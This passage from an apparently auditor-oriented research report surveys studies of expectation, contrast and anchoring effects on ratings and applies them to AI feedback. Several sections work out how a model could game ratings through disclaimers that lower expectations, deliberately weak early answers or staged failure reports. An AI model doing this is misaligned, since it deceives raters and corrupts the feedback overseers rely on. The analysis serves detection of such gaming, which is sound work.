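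The second experiment gave 1,024 people in Bonn an object and asked how they liked it compared with an alternative, treating a strong preference for the object they had as a sign of loss aversion. They then received a different object, with either no chance or a 50% chance that the experimenter would swap it whatever they chose. A possible forced swap should make loss-averse people more willing to trade, because they can no longer count on keeping what they have. Overall, 38% chose to trade in either case. But with a possible forced swap, people who were more loss-averse became more willing to trade, and gain-seeking people became less willing. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Goette, Graeber and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, had already reported such differences in an initial experiment and an exact replication.

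This is good evidence that an average of zero can hide real reactions to expectations. The explanation fits the trading results better than the work results, where the average effect was clearly positive before anyone sorted people by attitude. It also leaves most individual behaviour unexplained, since expectations and attitudes together accounted for about 2% of the variation in who traded. The switch from a negative to a positive reaction came at a λ of about 1.5, not at 1 as predicted.

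A quick quiz about gambles may not help an auditor identify loss-averse raters. When Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured loss aversion through lottery choices, the results hardly correlated with their measure based on work (0.09) and didn't predict how people reacted to changed expectations.

### Do expectations have to sink in?

Heffetz suggests a different explanation, that a belief starts to act as a reference point only when it has sunk in. People might pass a quiz about a 10% chance without feeling that the event is unlikely. An email from Daniel Kahneman prompted this explanation. Kahneman called the instructions in one such experiment "very clean" but "almost ridiculously complicated", and doubted that any psychologist would accept them as a good way to change expectations.

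He repeated the trading experiment with an extra exercise. Participants rolled a die 18 times, coloured a box red or blue after each roll, counted the boxes and described how likely various outcomes felt. Some practised with the one-in-six odds that would decide whether they could trade, and others with irrelevant even odds. Both exercises took the same time and came after the same explanation of the rules, so any difference between the groups would have to come from experience of the relevant odds.

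Heffetz pooled his two trading experiments with two earlier ones by Heffetz and List, for a total of 822 people. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people chose an object when the coin had assigned it to them.

| What people practised | Trade unlikely | Trade likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or irrelevant odds | 7 | 21 |
| The relevant odds | 20 | 2 |

Under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the number should be at least as high when trade is unlikely as when it is likely. That was true only for people who had practised with the relevant odds. The difference between the rows has a p-value of 0.02. Heffetz calls this suggestive because he reserves "significant" for values below 0.005.

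The exercise had no clear effect in the counting task. Heffetz tried it with 127 people and then, in a version tailored more closely to the task, with 120 more. After practice with the relevant odds, people who were more likely to get $14 stopped $0.56 earlier than the others in the first experiment and $1.22 later in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Expectations also don't always need practice to sink in. Heffetz cites an experiment by Gill and Prowse (2012) in which people competed in pairs and their reference points seemed to adjust almost instantly. The idea that expectations must sink in before they act as reference points is therefore a promising explanation for the trading results, but not yet a general rule.

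### Do most people use another reference point?

Perhaps most people don't compare outcomes with expectations. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) studied choices between gambles with payoffs of up to a week's salary and estimated which reference point best explained people's choices. The most common were the status quo and a "security level", the highest payoff a person could guarantee by choosing the right gamble. They found little support for reference points based on expectations.

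If a programmer judges a patch only against the status quo, the assistant gains nothing by warning her that "this may not be fixable." A security level would be easier to influence, because the warning would make her consider complete failure as the worst outcome. An ordinary patch would then look better by comparison. This is an extrapolation, since the theory is about choosing between gambles, which she isn't doing.

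The experiments by Campos-Mercade and colleagues count against the strongest version of this explanation. Reactions to a change in the odds of a forced swap varied with loss aversion in both the trading and the work experiments. If everyone used a fixed reference point, the change would have affected nobody, and reactions wouldn't have varied. But in the work experiment, people reacted less to expectations than their measured attitudes implied. Measurement error could cause that, and so could a reference point that depends partly on expectations and partly on something else, such as the status quo.

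The most reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole seems to be that expectations can act as reference points, but that the effect is often smaller than it appeared in the first experiments, varies between people, and depends on how they came to hold the expectation.

### From people's own payoffs to someone else's work

People in these experiments were working for their own money or choosing a gift to take home, whereas a rater judges someone else's work. The difference may be small for a user, who needs the patch to fix her own bug. But a paid annotator normally earns the same whether the patch works or not, so she may not feel a poor one as a loss. An AI judge has no payoff to gain or lose, and these experiments provide no evidence about how it would react to a disclaimer.

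Economists also measured outcomes other than ratings, so some of their null results are less reassuring than they look. In the counting task, the effect of the fixed payment depends on η(λ − 1). A person who weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1) should therefore show no effect, either there or in the trading experiment with forced swaps, however strongly she feels both. But her ratings would still depend on what she expected, because a lower expectation turns the same patch into a larger gain.

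Even gain-seeking raters should give higher ratings when they expect less. Under the toy rule from the previous section, a rater with λ = 2 gives a patch of quality 6 an 8 if she expected a 4, and a 2 if she expected an 8. A gain-seeking rater with λ = 0.5 gives it an 8 and a 5 in the same two cases. The gap shrinks from six points to three, but a warning that lowers expectations still raises both raters' scores. Loss-averse and gain-seeking people react in opposite ways in the trading experiment, so their reactions can cancel out on average, but their ratings would move in the same direction. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that a feedback process is free of this problem because expectations had no average effect on people trading mugs.

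Gain-seeking raters also weaken the protection against deliberate ups and downs in quality, because Popescu and Wu's result depends on loss aversion. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that about a quarter of the people in their experiments were gain-seeking, and they cite estimates as high as 59% in the general population. A developer who collects ratings from ordinary users therefore can't assume that the protection holds.

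The biggest problem with applying the mug experiments to raters is that people can draw inferences from an assistant's forecast. Ericson and Fuster got their well-known result only after they let people see that a coin had set the odds. But a user will reasonably take "this may be hard to fix" as information about the bug, the assistant or both. She might admire the patch more because the bug was hard, or look for faults because the assistant sounded unsure. Ericson and Fuster's earlier version suggests that such inferences could be strong enough to reverse the result, so an auditor can't use the mug experiments to predict whether a disclaimer will raise or lower ratings.

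### One disclaimer or several turns

If an expectation must sink in before it acts as a reference point, a single disclaimer may have little effect, even if the user understands it. In the trading experiments, people who understood the odds but had not practised with them showed no sign of using them as a reference point.

Several turns of experience are closer to the exercise with the die. A user who has watched three attempts fail has felt disappointed three times and doesn't have to imagine that the bug might be hard to fix. When the fourth attempt works, she may judge it against those failures. On this view, what she goes through between a warning and the result matters more than how long she waits, so a warning followed by ten minutes of silence could have less effect than two minutes of visible failure.

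For a model that gains from low expectations, a disclaimer would then be easy to add but have little effect, and doing poor work early on would lower expectations more but earn low ratings. On long jobs, the model could lower expectations without those low ratings. A coding agent often reports its progress as it works, and a series of messages about failed tests and abandoned ideas lets the user experience some of the failure before she has anything to rate. Honest progress reports would have the same effect, so finding such messages doesn't by itself show that training reinforced them because they lower expectations.

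This evidence does not show that short disclaimers are harmless. Heffetz's exercise worked for trading but not for counting, and it dealt with numerical odds, which are harder to grasp than a plain remark about a bug. He suggests that simply giving someone a mug may make an expectation sink in better than carefully explaining a random procedure. "This may not be fixable" is short, easy to picture and about something the user already worries about, so it might sink in at once. None of these experiments compared one sentence with several turns of experience, and none shows how many turns it takes for an expectation to sink in.

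## Estimate how much the previous item changes the next rating

The items a rater has already scored in a session can set a standard for the next one, even if nobody has told her what to expect. If she has just scored an excellent patch, it is still fresh in her mind when she opens another. Researchers have measured how much each item changes the judgment of the next among job interviewers, investors and text annotators, who also judge items in sequence.

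### Interviews in near-random order

The closest match to a rating session is in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024), which uses records from two German selection processes, one for a prestigious government-funded study grant and one for jobs and internships at a large consulting company.

For the grant, each evaluator interviews twelve students over two days and rates them from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a vote to admit. At the company, each evaluator typically interviews three applicants in a day and rates them from 1 to 3, where 3 is a recommendation to offer the job. Neither process has a daily quota, so a strong candidate doesn't take a place from the next one. The records cover 29,466 grant interviews and 8,423 hiring interviews.

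The order of the candidates was close to random, so a good candidate was about as likely to follow a weak one as a strong one. Three people independently assessed each candidate. To explain one evaluator's rating, Radbruch and Schiprowski measured the candidate's quality by the average of the other two ratings. Those two evaluators had seen different people before that candidate, so their ratings weren't influenced by the people the first evaluator had just seen.

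The table shows how much a rating changed, in standard deviations, when measured quality rose by one standard deviation.

| | Grant | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's own quality | +0.349 | +0.234 |
| The previous candidate's quality | −0.091 | −0.117 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 26% | 50% |

The hiring figure is 45% without controls for candidate and evaluator characteristics. On the grant's ten-point scale, a better previous candidate lowered the next candidate's rating by about 0.16 points, while the next candidate's own higher quality raised it by about 0.63 points.

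Both effects look small partly because two other people's impressions are a noisy measure of quality. When Radbruch and Schiprowski corrected for the noise, a candidate who was really one point better received a rating about one point higher. The next candidate's rating was about 0.3 points lower in the grant interviews and 0.6 points lower in the hiring interviews.

After a yes vote, the chance of another yes fell by about 6 percentage points for the grant, from an average of 37% (a relative drop of roughly 15%), and by about 13 points in hiring, from an average of 31% (roughly 40%). A candidate was about a fifth less likely to get the grant or the job in the end if one of the people interviewed just before her received an extra yes vote.

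### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The previous candidate mattered most early in a sequence. In the grant interviews, a yes vote for one candidate lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by about 10 percentage points in the second and third slots, but by only about 3 points in the last three. In hiring, the drop was 15 points in the second slot and 9 in the third. Hiring sequences were shorter, which may explain why the average effect was larger there.

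A gap of an hour or more between interviews roughly halved the effect, and a night's sleep nearly removed it. But evaluators who had worked more interview days showed the same effect as beginners, and interviewer training made no difference.

A candidate affected the next one's rating more when the two were similar. Radbruch and Schiprowski counted how many characteristics, such as gender and field of study, two candidates shared. When the previous candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate two places earlier did, a yes vote for the previous candidate lowered the current one's chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points. When the previous candidate resembled the current one less, the drop was about 2 points. In hiring, the previous candidate's analytical skills also affected the next candidate's score for analytical skills more than for social skills. A rater might likewise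 compare two code patches more readily than a patch and a poem, and an unusually clear explanation might lower the next answer's score for clarity more than for accuracy.

### Why the last candidate counts most

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain these patterns through memory. In simplified form, their model of an evaluator's judgment is

V = q + σ(q − n).

Here q is the candidate's quality and n is a norm, an average of the candidates the evaluator remembers, weighted toward recent and similar ones. The factor σ grows with the gap between q and n, because large differences attract more attention. The formula resembles Kőszegi and Rabin's, but the reference point comes from memory instead of expectation, and falling short of the norm doesn't count more than exceeding it.

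The researchers fitted the model to the grant interviews using only recency to set the weights, and found that each step back in the sequence cut a candidate's weight by about 70%. The previous candidate therefore makes up about 70% of the norm late in a long sequence. Memories of candidates also interfere with each other, since candidates seen 45 to 90 minutes earlier had a stronger effect when the evaluator had no other interview in between.

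The evidence fits less well with the theory that evaluators use each candidate to learn how high the standard should be. A common version of that theory gives every earlier candidate the same weight, whatever the order, and experienced evaluators should have less to learn.

The other possibility is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a good draw makes a bad one more likely. This would be a form of assimilation, because the evaluator would expect a weak candidate after a strong one and move her rating towards that expectation. The effect should then be stronger after a streak, but two yes votes in a row didn't lower the next vote more than a single yes vote did. The gambler's fallacy also doesn't easily explain why similarity matters. Radbruch and Schiprowski reject only simple versions of both explanations, and more complicated versions could still account for part of the effect.

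In early 2023, the grant programme added the contrast effect to its briefing for evaluators, with a summary of the findings and advice on how to counteract it. The effect didn't shrink noticeably, and the estimates rule out a reduction of half or more. Instructing raters to "judge each answer on its own merits" is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Changing the process may work better. In simulations, ordering candidates so that consecutive ones were less alike cut the effect on votes by about 40%. Adding independent interviews also helped, but halving the effect on final decisions took about ten interviews per candidate instead of three.

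### Earnings news: perception or expectation?

Contrast affects judgments of numerical news as well as interviewers' personal impressions, even when mistakes cost money. In *A Tough Act to Follow*, Hartzmark and Shue (2017) studied 75,897 earnings announcements by companies on the US stock market between 1984 and 2013. They compared how far each company beat or missed analysts' forecasts with the surprises that large companies had announced on the previous trading day.

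Share returns on the same earnings news were about half a percentage point lower when the previous day's earnings surprises were in the best tenth than when they were in the worst tenth. The difference disappeared within about 50 trading days, which suggests investors had misjudged the news and later corrected themselves. Surprises from two or three days earlier had no significant effect.

The distortion appeared in a company's share price only once the company had announced its own results. If good news the day before had changed what investors expected from the company, the price should have moved then. Hartzmark and Shue therefore call the distortion an error of perception, not of expectation.

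By analogy, weak early work could make a later answer look better even if the rater's forecast for that answer never changed. This supports the idea that a model could gain from poor work early in a session, but it is little evidence about disclaimers, which have to change the forecast to work. An auditor who finds contrast between successive items therefore hasn't proved that raters respond to a model's comments about its work.

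### Towards the last answer, away from the last item

A judgment can also move towards the previous one. In *Psychophysics and the judgment of price* (Matthews and Stewart, 2009), people guessed the prices of chairs or women's shoes from photographs, one after another. Their guesses moved towards the price they had guessed for the previous item but away from that item's true price.

The two effects are compatible because a guess can differ from the true price. The regression for shoes estimates the effect of the previous guess while holding the previous true price constant, and vice versa. Suppose two people have each just seen a pair of shoes worth £60, but one guessed £50 and the other £70. On average, the second person's next guess will be about £3.20 higher than the first person's. Now suppose both guessed £60, but one pair was worth £40 and the other £80. On average, the person who saw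 the £80 pair will make a next guess about £2 lower than the other person's.

A simple rule produces both effects. If J is a guess, P is a true price and n is the item's place in the sequence, then

Jₙ = Jₙ₋₁ + k(Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁).

The person starts from the number she just gave, then adjusts it by some fraction k of how much more or less valuable the new item looks than the previous one. Her new guess therefore rises with her previous guess and falls with the previous item's true price. Real guesses follow this rule only loosely, since events on the previous trial explained about 4% of the variation in them.

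The rule also fits the results when Matthews and Stewart told another group the true price after each guess. These people could start from the true price instead of their own guess. Their next guess moved towards the previous item's true price, and the influence of their own previous guess largely disappeared.

Without feedback, the two effects nearly cancel. Shoes worth £10 more directly lower the next guess by about 50p, but they also raise the current guess by about £4.30, which raises the next one by about 70p. An auditor who only correlates successive ratings would see the assimilation and miss the contrast. To separate the two effects, she needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same rater, as Radbruch and Schiprowski had.

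In the interviews, even the evaluator's own previous yes made another yes less likely. The interviews may differ from the price guesses because interviewers are trying to tell candidates apart, while people unsure what shoes cost have little to go on except their last guess. Raters who score answers on an unfamiliar 100-point scale may be more like the people guessing prices.

### Text annotation

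Annotators label and score text for much the same purpose as the raters who train language models. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) tested whether an annotator's previous answer predicted the next one after accounting for a reference answer, usually from experts.

On yes-or-no questions, workers' previous answers did affect their next ones. Some workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and others judged which of two events came first. Among reasonably accurate workers, having just given an answer lowered the odds of giving it again by about 16% in the first task and 43% in the second. If workers had a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite one, their chance of repeating it would be about 46% in the first task and 36% in the second. These tasks have correct answers and involve little sense of gain or loss, so the gambler's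 fallacy is at least as plausible an explanation as contrast.

Scores for machine translations showed the opposite pattern. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each translation preserved the meaning. Among good workers, each extra point on the previous score raised the next by about 0.03 points, roughly 4% of the effect of the translation's own quality. The effect fell by about two thirds from the first third of a batch of 100 to the last, perhaps because workers settled on how to use the scale. But Mathur and colleagues didn't separate the previous score from the previous translation's quality, so their small positive figure could hide some contrast, as with the shoe prices.

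Averaging more raters' scores doesn't remove the effect of the previous item if they all see the same order. Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one, and the gap was still 0.12 after averaging 15 raters' scores. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a different random order so that the errors tend to cancel out.

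Evidence on sentiment is weaker. The same researchers examined ratings of emotions such as anger and joy in news headlines, and found no significant effect among workers who broadly agreed with experts. However, the dataset was small, and workers gave six other ratings between successive ratings of the same emotion, which may have weakened any effect.

Labels can also drift over a session without influence from the previous item. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 people labelled tweets in batches of 50. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. The annotators may have grown tired, or early tweets may have changed how they saw later ones. Beck and colleagues couldn't distinguish these explanations because everyone who labelled a given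 batch saw its tweets in the same order. An auditor who finds that ratings rise or fall during a session should therefore rule out fatigue before attributing the change to the model.

### A range for rating sessions

For a paid rater who scores separate answers one at a time, a defensible range is from no effect to a contrast effect about half as strong as the effect of an answer's own quality. Hiring interviews support the top of the range and translation scores support the bottom, with slight assimilation also possible. For careful overall judgments, a reasonable working estimate is a contrast effect a quarter as strong as that of the answer's own quality, the figure from the grant interviews. The effect should be larger among the first few answers and when successive answers are similar, and smaller after a break.

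The toy rating rule used earlier falls within this range. Its rater moves her expectation halfway towards the quality of each answer. Making the previous answer one point better lowers the next rating by 25% as much as making the next answer one point better would raise it if that answer beats her expectation, and by 33% as much if it falls short. The toy rule therefore doesn't greatly exaggerate how much one answer affects the next rating.

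If the next rating rises by a quarter of the previous answer's drop in rating, an answer that is two points worse than it could have been loses two points and gains the next answer half a point. If the next rating rises by half of the drop, the next answer gains one point. Ignoring any effect on later ratings, a model benefits from giving a deliberately weak answer only if the next rating counts more than four times as much as the weak answer's own in the first case, or more than twice as much in the second.

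The effect on a whole batch may be larger. In the grant interviews, a candidate's rating also depended on candidates other than the previous one, including later ones, probably because evaluators adjusted their ratings after seeing everyone. Adding up the separate estimates for the first of twelve candidates, a one standard deviation drop in her quality lowers her own rating by 0.35 standard deviations and raises the other eleven ratings by a combined 0.41. These estimates imply that a group of uniformly better candidates would get slightly lower ratings, which is hard to believe, so the true gain to the others is probably smaller. But they suggest that weak work may lower the total rating only a little when a rater grades a closed batch on a curve. A model benefits only if the other answers in the batch are also its own, because in a session that mixes several models, its weak answer helps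 its competitors.

### Successive turns from one model

The effect could be stronger or weaker in a conversation than in a series of interviews, or it could reverse. Two turns about the same bug are more alike than two job candidates and may come only seconds apart. If memory works as Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest, raters should compare each turn mainly with the previous one, which would strengthen the contrast effect.

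But an interviewer learns almost nothing about the next candidate's ability from the previous interview, whereas a user learns a lot about an assistant's second answer from its first. A user who catches the assistant in an error has good reason to check its next answer more carefully, and one who has seen three good patches may accept a fourth without running it. Both reactions would push the next rating in the same direction as the last. A weak first answer would then get a low rating itself and, by reducing the user's trust, lower later ratings too.

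Earlier turns can also change the quality of later ones. A poor first patch may leave the code worse, or reveal the cause of the bug and make the second patch better. Radbruch and Schiprowski could separate quality from contrast because the order of candidates was nearly random and each candidate's quality didn't depend on who came before. Nobody can shuffle the turns of a real conversation, so higher ratings after a weak turn don't by themselves show that the rater lowered her standard.

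## Find out which way expectations push ratings of AI systems

The interview records can't show what happens when someone hears in advance how good the next candidate will be. Experiments on AI systems come closer, because researchers describe a system to people before letting them use and rate it. The two most relevant experiments had opposite results. People who had expected more gave higher ratings after use in one experiment and lower ratings in the other. An auditor needs to know why the results differ before deciding whether to look for boasting or modesty.

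### Expecting more and rating higher

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first read a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they would use, a third read about a better model, which oversold theirs, and the rest read about a worse one. Someone in the oversold group might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5.

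People's ratings before they used the model followed the page:

| Page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Everyone then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and turning sets of letters into funny phrases. Afterwards, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but the gap between them "did not fully close". Morabito and colleagues don't give each group's final average or a significance test for the remaining gap, so its size is uncertain.

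The oversold group finished with the higher opinion, even though two thirds of it used the weakest models and two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. The groups differed this way because a page can oversell a model only if there is a better one above it.

The researchers also looked at what predicted a change of opinion. When the model met a person's expectations one standard deviation better, their rating of its usefulness rose by 0.47 standard deviations and their rating of its intelligence by 0.50. Growing confidence in working with the model had similar effects (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the finished work had almost no effect (−0.01 and 0.11, neither significant).

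These figures don't show that users fail to notice quality, because they measure how much people changed their minds, not how highly they rated the model in the end. Someone who expects an excellent model and gets one has no reason to change her mind. The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with human grades at only about 0.3, about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. The link with met expectations is partly circular, since a person whose opinion has just risen will tend to say that the model did better than she expected. Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because nobody in the experiment compared two answers side by side.

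The pages also changed how people worked in the letters task. Undersold users sent fewer and longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions, while oversold users tended to issue short commands. Undersold users' confidence rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale and oversold users' fell by 0.08, though the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). A modest description might therefore raise ratings by getting users to contribute more, even if they feel no relief or disappointment. An auditor who finds that modest language raises ratings shouldn't assume that contrast is the cause.

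### Expecting less and rating higher

An older study found the opposite. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked people to plan a holiday with a chatbot. One of five trained human operators played the chatbot, without knowing how the researchers had described it to each participant. The description was a single sentence comparing the bot to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. An earlier survey had found that people associate the first two with low competence and the others with high competence.

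| Description | Usability expected (1–5) | Usability after the chat (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low competence | 2.41 | 4.02 |
| High competence | 3.10 | 3.58 |

People who had expected an incompetent bot also wanted to keep using it more (4.25 against 3.42). Each group had only 56 people, but usability ratings differed by about half a standard deviation, and the desire to keep using the bot differed by more. The conversations themselves don't seem to explain this, since a standard analysis of word use found no significant differences between the groups.

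The descriptions also differed in warmth. People expected more warmth from the toddler and the trained professional than from the others (3.53 against 2.71), but after the chat their warmth ratings for the two groups were nearly the same (3.64 against 3.50, not significant). Warm descriptions still made people more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85) and kept them chatting about four minutes longer. Khadpe and colleagues read this as some support for assimilation, but the support is weak because the ratings of warmth itself barely differed.

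### Final ratings and changes in ratings

Part of the disagreement disappears once final ratings are separated from changes in ratings. Let G be the gap between the people who expected more and those who expected less, measured before use, and let f be the share of that gap that remains afterwards. Then:

- If the reward is the final rating, overselling gains f × G.
- If the reward is the change in rating, underselling gains (1 − f) × G.

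If the gap narrows without closing, f lies between 0 and 1 and both gains are positive. One scheme would then reward boasting and the other underselling, even with the same ratings from the same users. If the gap reverses, f is negative and both schemes reward underselling.

The table applies this to both experiments. For Morabito and colleagues, it assumes that 30% of the gap in intelligence ratings remained, a figure chosen only for illustration.

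| Ratings | Gap before | Gap after | Reward for the final rating favours | Reward for the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues, usability | 0.69 | −0.44 | Low competence, by 0.44 | Low competence, by 1.13 |
| Khadpe and colleagues, warmth | 0.82 | 0.14 | Warm, by 0.14 | Cold, by 0.68 |
| Morabito and colleagues, intelligence | 0.67 | 0.20 (assumed) | Overselling, by 0.20 | Underselling, by 0.47 |

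Most feedback processes reward the final rating, since a star or a thumbs up records what the user thinks at that moment. But some developers ask whether the product met expectations, or measure whether a user's mood improved during a conversation, which comes close to rewarding the change from where the user started. Morabito and colleagues asked users after every task whether the model had met their expectations. In the letters task, undersold users gave an average of 2.37, compared with 2.06 for oversold users, on a scale where 2 means that the model met expectations and 3 that it exceeded them. Some of that difference arose because the undersold users had better models. Still, which group answered more favourably depended on the question, as the oversold group came out ahead on others in the same survey.

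A rise in ratings among undersold users also isn't evidence of contrast. If f were zero, expectations would have no effect on anyone's final opinion, but the undersold group's ratings would still have risen more because they started lower. To find out which way expectations push ratings, an auditor should compare the groups' final opinions.

### Why the final ratings disagree

The final ratings also conflict, so the distinction between levels and changes doesn't fully explain the differences. Low expectations helped the travel bot on both measures.

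The difference between competence and warmth doesn't explain the disagreement either, because both experiments varied the system's described competence. Their rating questions also overlapped, since participants in both rated how easy the system was to use.

Length of use is no more promising as an explanation. The travel chats lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and the three tasks together took at least 15 minutes. Longer use might also make an expectation fade, but that would shrink the gap towards zero rather than reverse it.

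The human operators are a better candidate. In 2020, a chatbot that performed as well as a trained person would have surprised almost anyone, and average usability ratings rose after both kinds of description. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a system greatly exceeds expectations, but provides little evidence about what happens when one falls short. Morabito and colleagues used real models, some of them weak, and the oversold group's opinion did fall. If disappointment affected opinions as strongly as loss aversion suggests, that group should have ended with a lower opinion than the undersold group, but it didn't.

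The size of the surprise may matter too. In a second experiment, Khadpe and colleagues compared five descriptions of the bot, with about 20 people each. Only the toddler description stood out, with an average wish to keep using the bot of 4.42, compared with 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for a trained professional. From the student to the professional, perceived competence rose by 1.3 points on a five-point scale, but the wish to keep using the bot fell by only 0.2, which was not significant. This fits models from food-label research in which small mismatches produce assimilation and large ones produce contrast. If those models apply here, an ordinary disclaimer would raise a model's ratings much less than the toddler description raised the travel bot's.

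Another possible reason is that only some descriptions remain believable after use. A page with a real product name and benchmark scores is evidence about a model's ability, so a sensible user will still give it some weight after three short tasks. A user who has just booked two flights and a hotel through a bot described as a toddler has little reason to keep believing that description, but may still remember expecting little.

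This suggests that the direction in which expectations push the programmer's rating depends on what she can check. The warning "This may not be fixable" is plainly wrong once the patch works, so only her relief is left to affect her rating, and contrast seems more likely. The claim "This handles every edge case" is hard to check, so it can keep influencing her opinion of the code. Neither experiment tested this idea, but it gives an auditor a reason to analyse easily checked tasks separately.

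### When people believe an AI is helping

Placebo experiments remove the system, so its behavior can't affect the ratings. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people scrambled words to solve. They told some participants that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them, but no system adjusted it.

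In the main test, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more with the AI, and afterwards they still rated their performance with it more highly. Kosch and colleagues found no sign that the gap had shrunk with use. But people had solved nearly the same share of puzzles with the AI (61.2%) as without it (60.8%).

This is assimilation, in a task where people could hardly tell whether they had received any help. The effect depended on how the system was described. In an earlier experiment with 255 people, a supposed system that responded to errors raised people's ratings of their own performance, while the webcam system had no significant effect. Both experiments asked people to rate their own performance, not an AI's answer. A user who presses a thumbs up may be partly rating how well she thinks she did, but a paid annotator probably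 isn't.

A follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), tried to lower expectations. The researchers had 64 people identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen, half of the time with a fake AI supposedly switched on. They told one group that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the other that it had made performance worse and raised stress, and that it was unreliable. Both groups expected to do better with the AI on. Overall, people predicted about 142 correct answers out of 200 with it and 130 without it.

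They also did very slightly better with the AI on, answering correctly 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.4% with it off, and responding 7 milliseconds faster. Believing in an AI can therefore improve performance a little, though far less than people expected.

The warning may have failed because people didn't take it in. Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to another 90 people online and required half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half was less optimistic, averaging 4.6 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. They no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster with it.

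In the other two experiments, expectations were easier to lower than to raise. People who read no description of the travel bot gave it an average expected usability of 2.99. Comparing the bot to a toddler or a teenager lowered that to 2.41, while a high-competence description raised it only to 3.10. Underselling a language model lowered its expected intelligence by 0.54 points, and overselling it raised it by only 0.13. People may already think so well of AI systems that praise adds little. If so, a model has more room to lower expectations than to raise them. But the letter experiment shows that even a blunt warning can fail to lower them, so an auditor should measure what raters expect instead of inferring it from what they have read.

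### Refusals that users didn't expect

People also have expectations about whether a model will help at all. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to judge answers to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes. They gave each person a motive to imagine. The prepared answers ranged from a flat refusal to full help, and people rated each one for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and other qualities.

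How well an answer matched people's expectations explained more of the variation in each of these ratings than anything else the researchers measured. The imagined motive made little difference. Among the answers that withheld something, people preferred those that gave general information without usable details, which halved the negative reactions compared with flat refusals.

The finding suggests that people might react better to a refusal if the model had hinted earlier that the topic was difficult. It doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't set anyone's expectations. Only after reading an answer did people report whether it matched what they had expected, and those who liked it may have been more inclined to say that it did. If people reward answers for matching their expectations, rather than for exceeding them, a model does best by describing accurately how much it will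 help, and gains nothing by promising less.

The same study also tested five reward models and an AI judge, which often gave their lowest scores to partial answers, the type of refusal users liked best. A reward model may not reproduce even strong user reactions to unmet expectations. If developers train on a reward model instead of users' own ratings, an auditor has to test the reward model as well as the people.

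### AI judges

An AI judge usually reads the whole conversation at once, so its expectations can't rise during a wait. But text that sets a person's expectations can still change the score an AI judge gives.

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* covers three judges that return a score or a choice without written reasoning. The researchers collected 702,000 judgments of jokes, helpful answers and summaries, changing the information that accompanied each text but not the text itself. The table shows how much higher the judges scored a text, on a 100-point scale, when that information was favourable rather than unfavourable.

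| Information given to the judge | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| How readers had rated the text | 3.0 | 21.2 |
| How an earlier AI judge had scored it | 0.8 | 19.1 |

The judges' choices between two texts also changed. The researchers told them that 80% of readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, then swapped the figures. The swap reversed 10% to 40% of the choices, depending on the judge and the task, while repeating an identical request changed at most about 3%. The instructions told the judges to assess only the text and to treat the reader feedback as separate.

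These results look more like anchoring than an expectation effect. In anchoring, a number or verdict that a judge has already seen pulls the judgment towards it. The earlier scores and reader ratings were opinions about the text being assessed, not forecasts of a later text's quality, and the judge's scores always moved towards them. A judge could also have treated these opinions as evidence, as a person might on hearing that most readers liked a book. Nothing in the results resembles disappointment, where a favourable opinion sets a standard that the text then fails to meet.

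A label saying whether a human or an AI wrote the text is closer to an expectation, because it describes the source rather than the text. It moved absolute scores by less than 2 points. But when judges chose between two texts, labelling one as human and the other as AI shifted one judge's preference on summaries by 32 percentage points. For most judges and tasks, the human label made a text more likely to be chosen. Comparing the texts didn't remove the labels' effect, because each text carried its own label.

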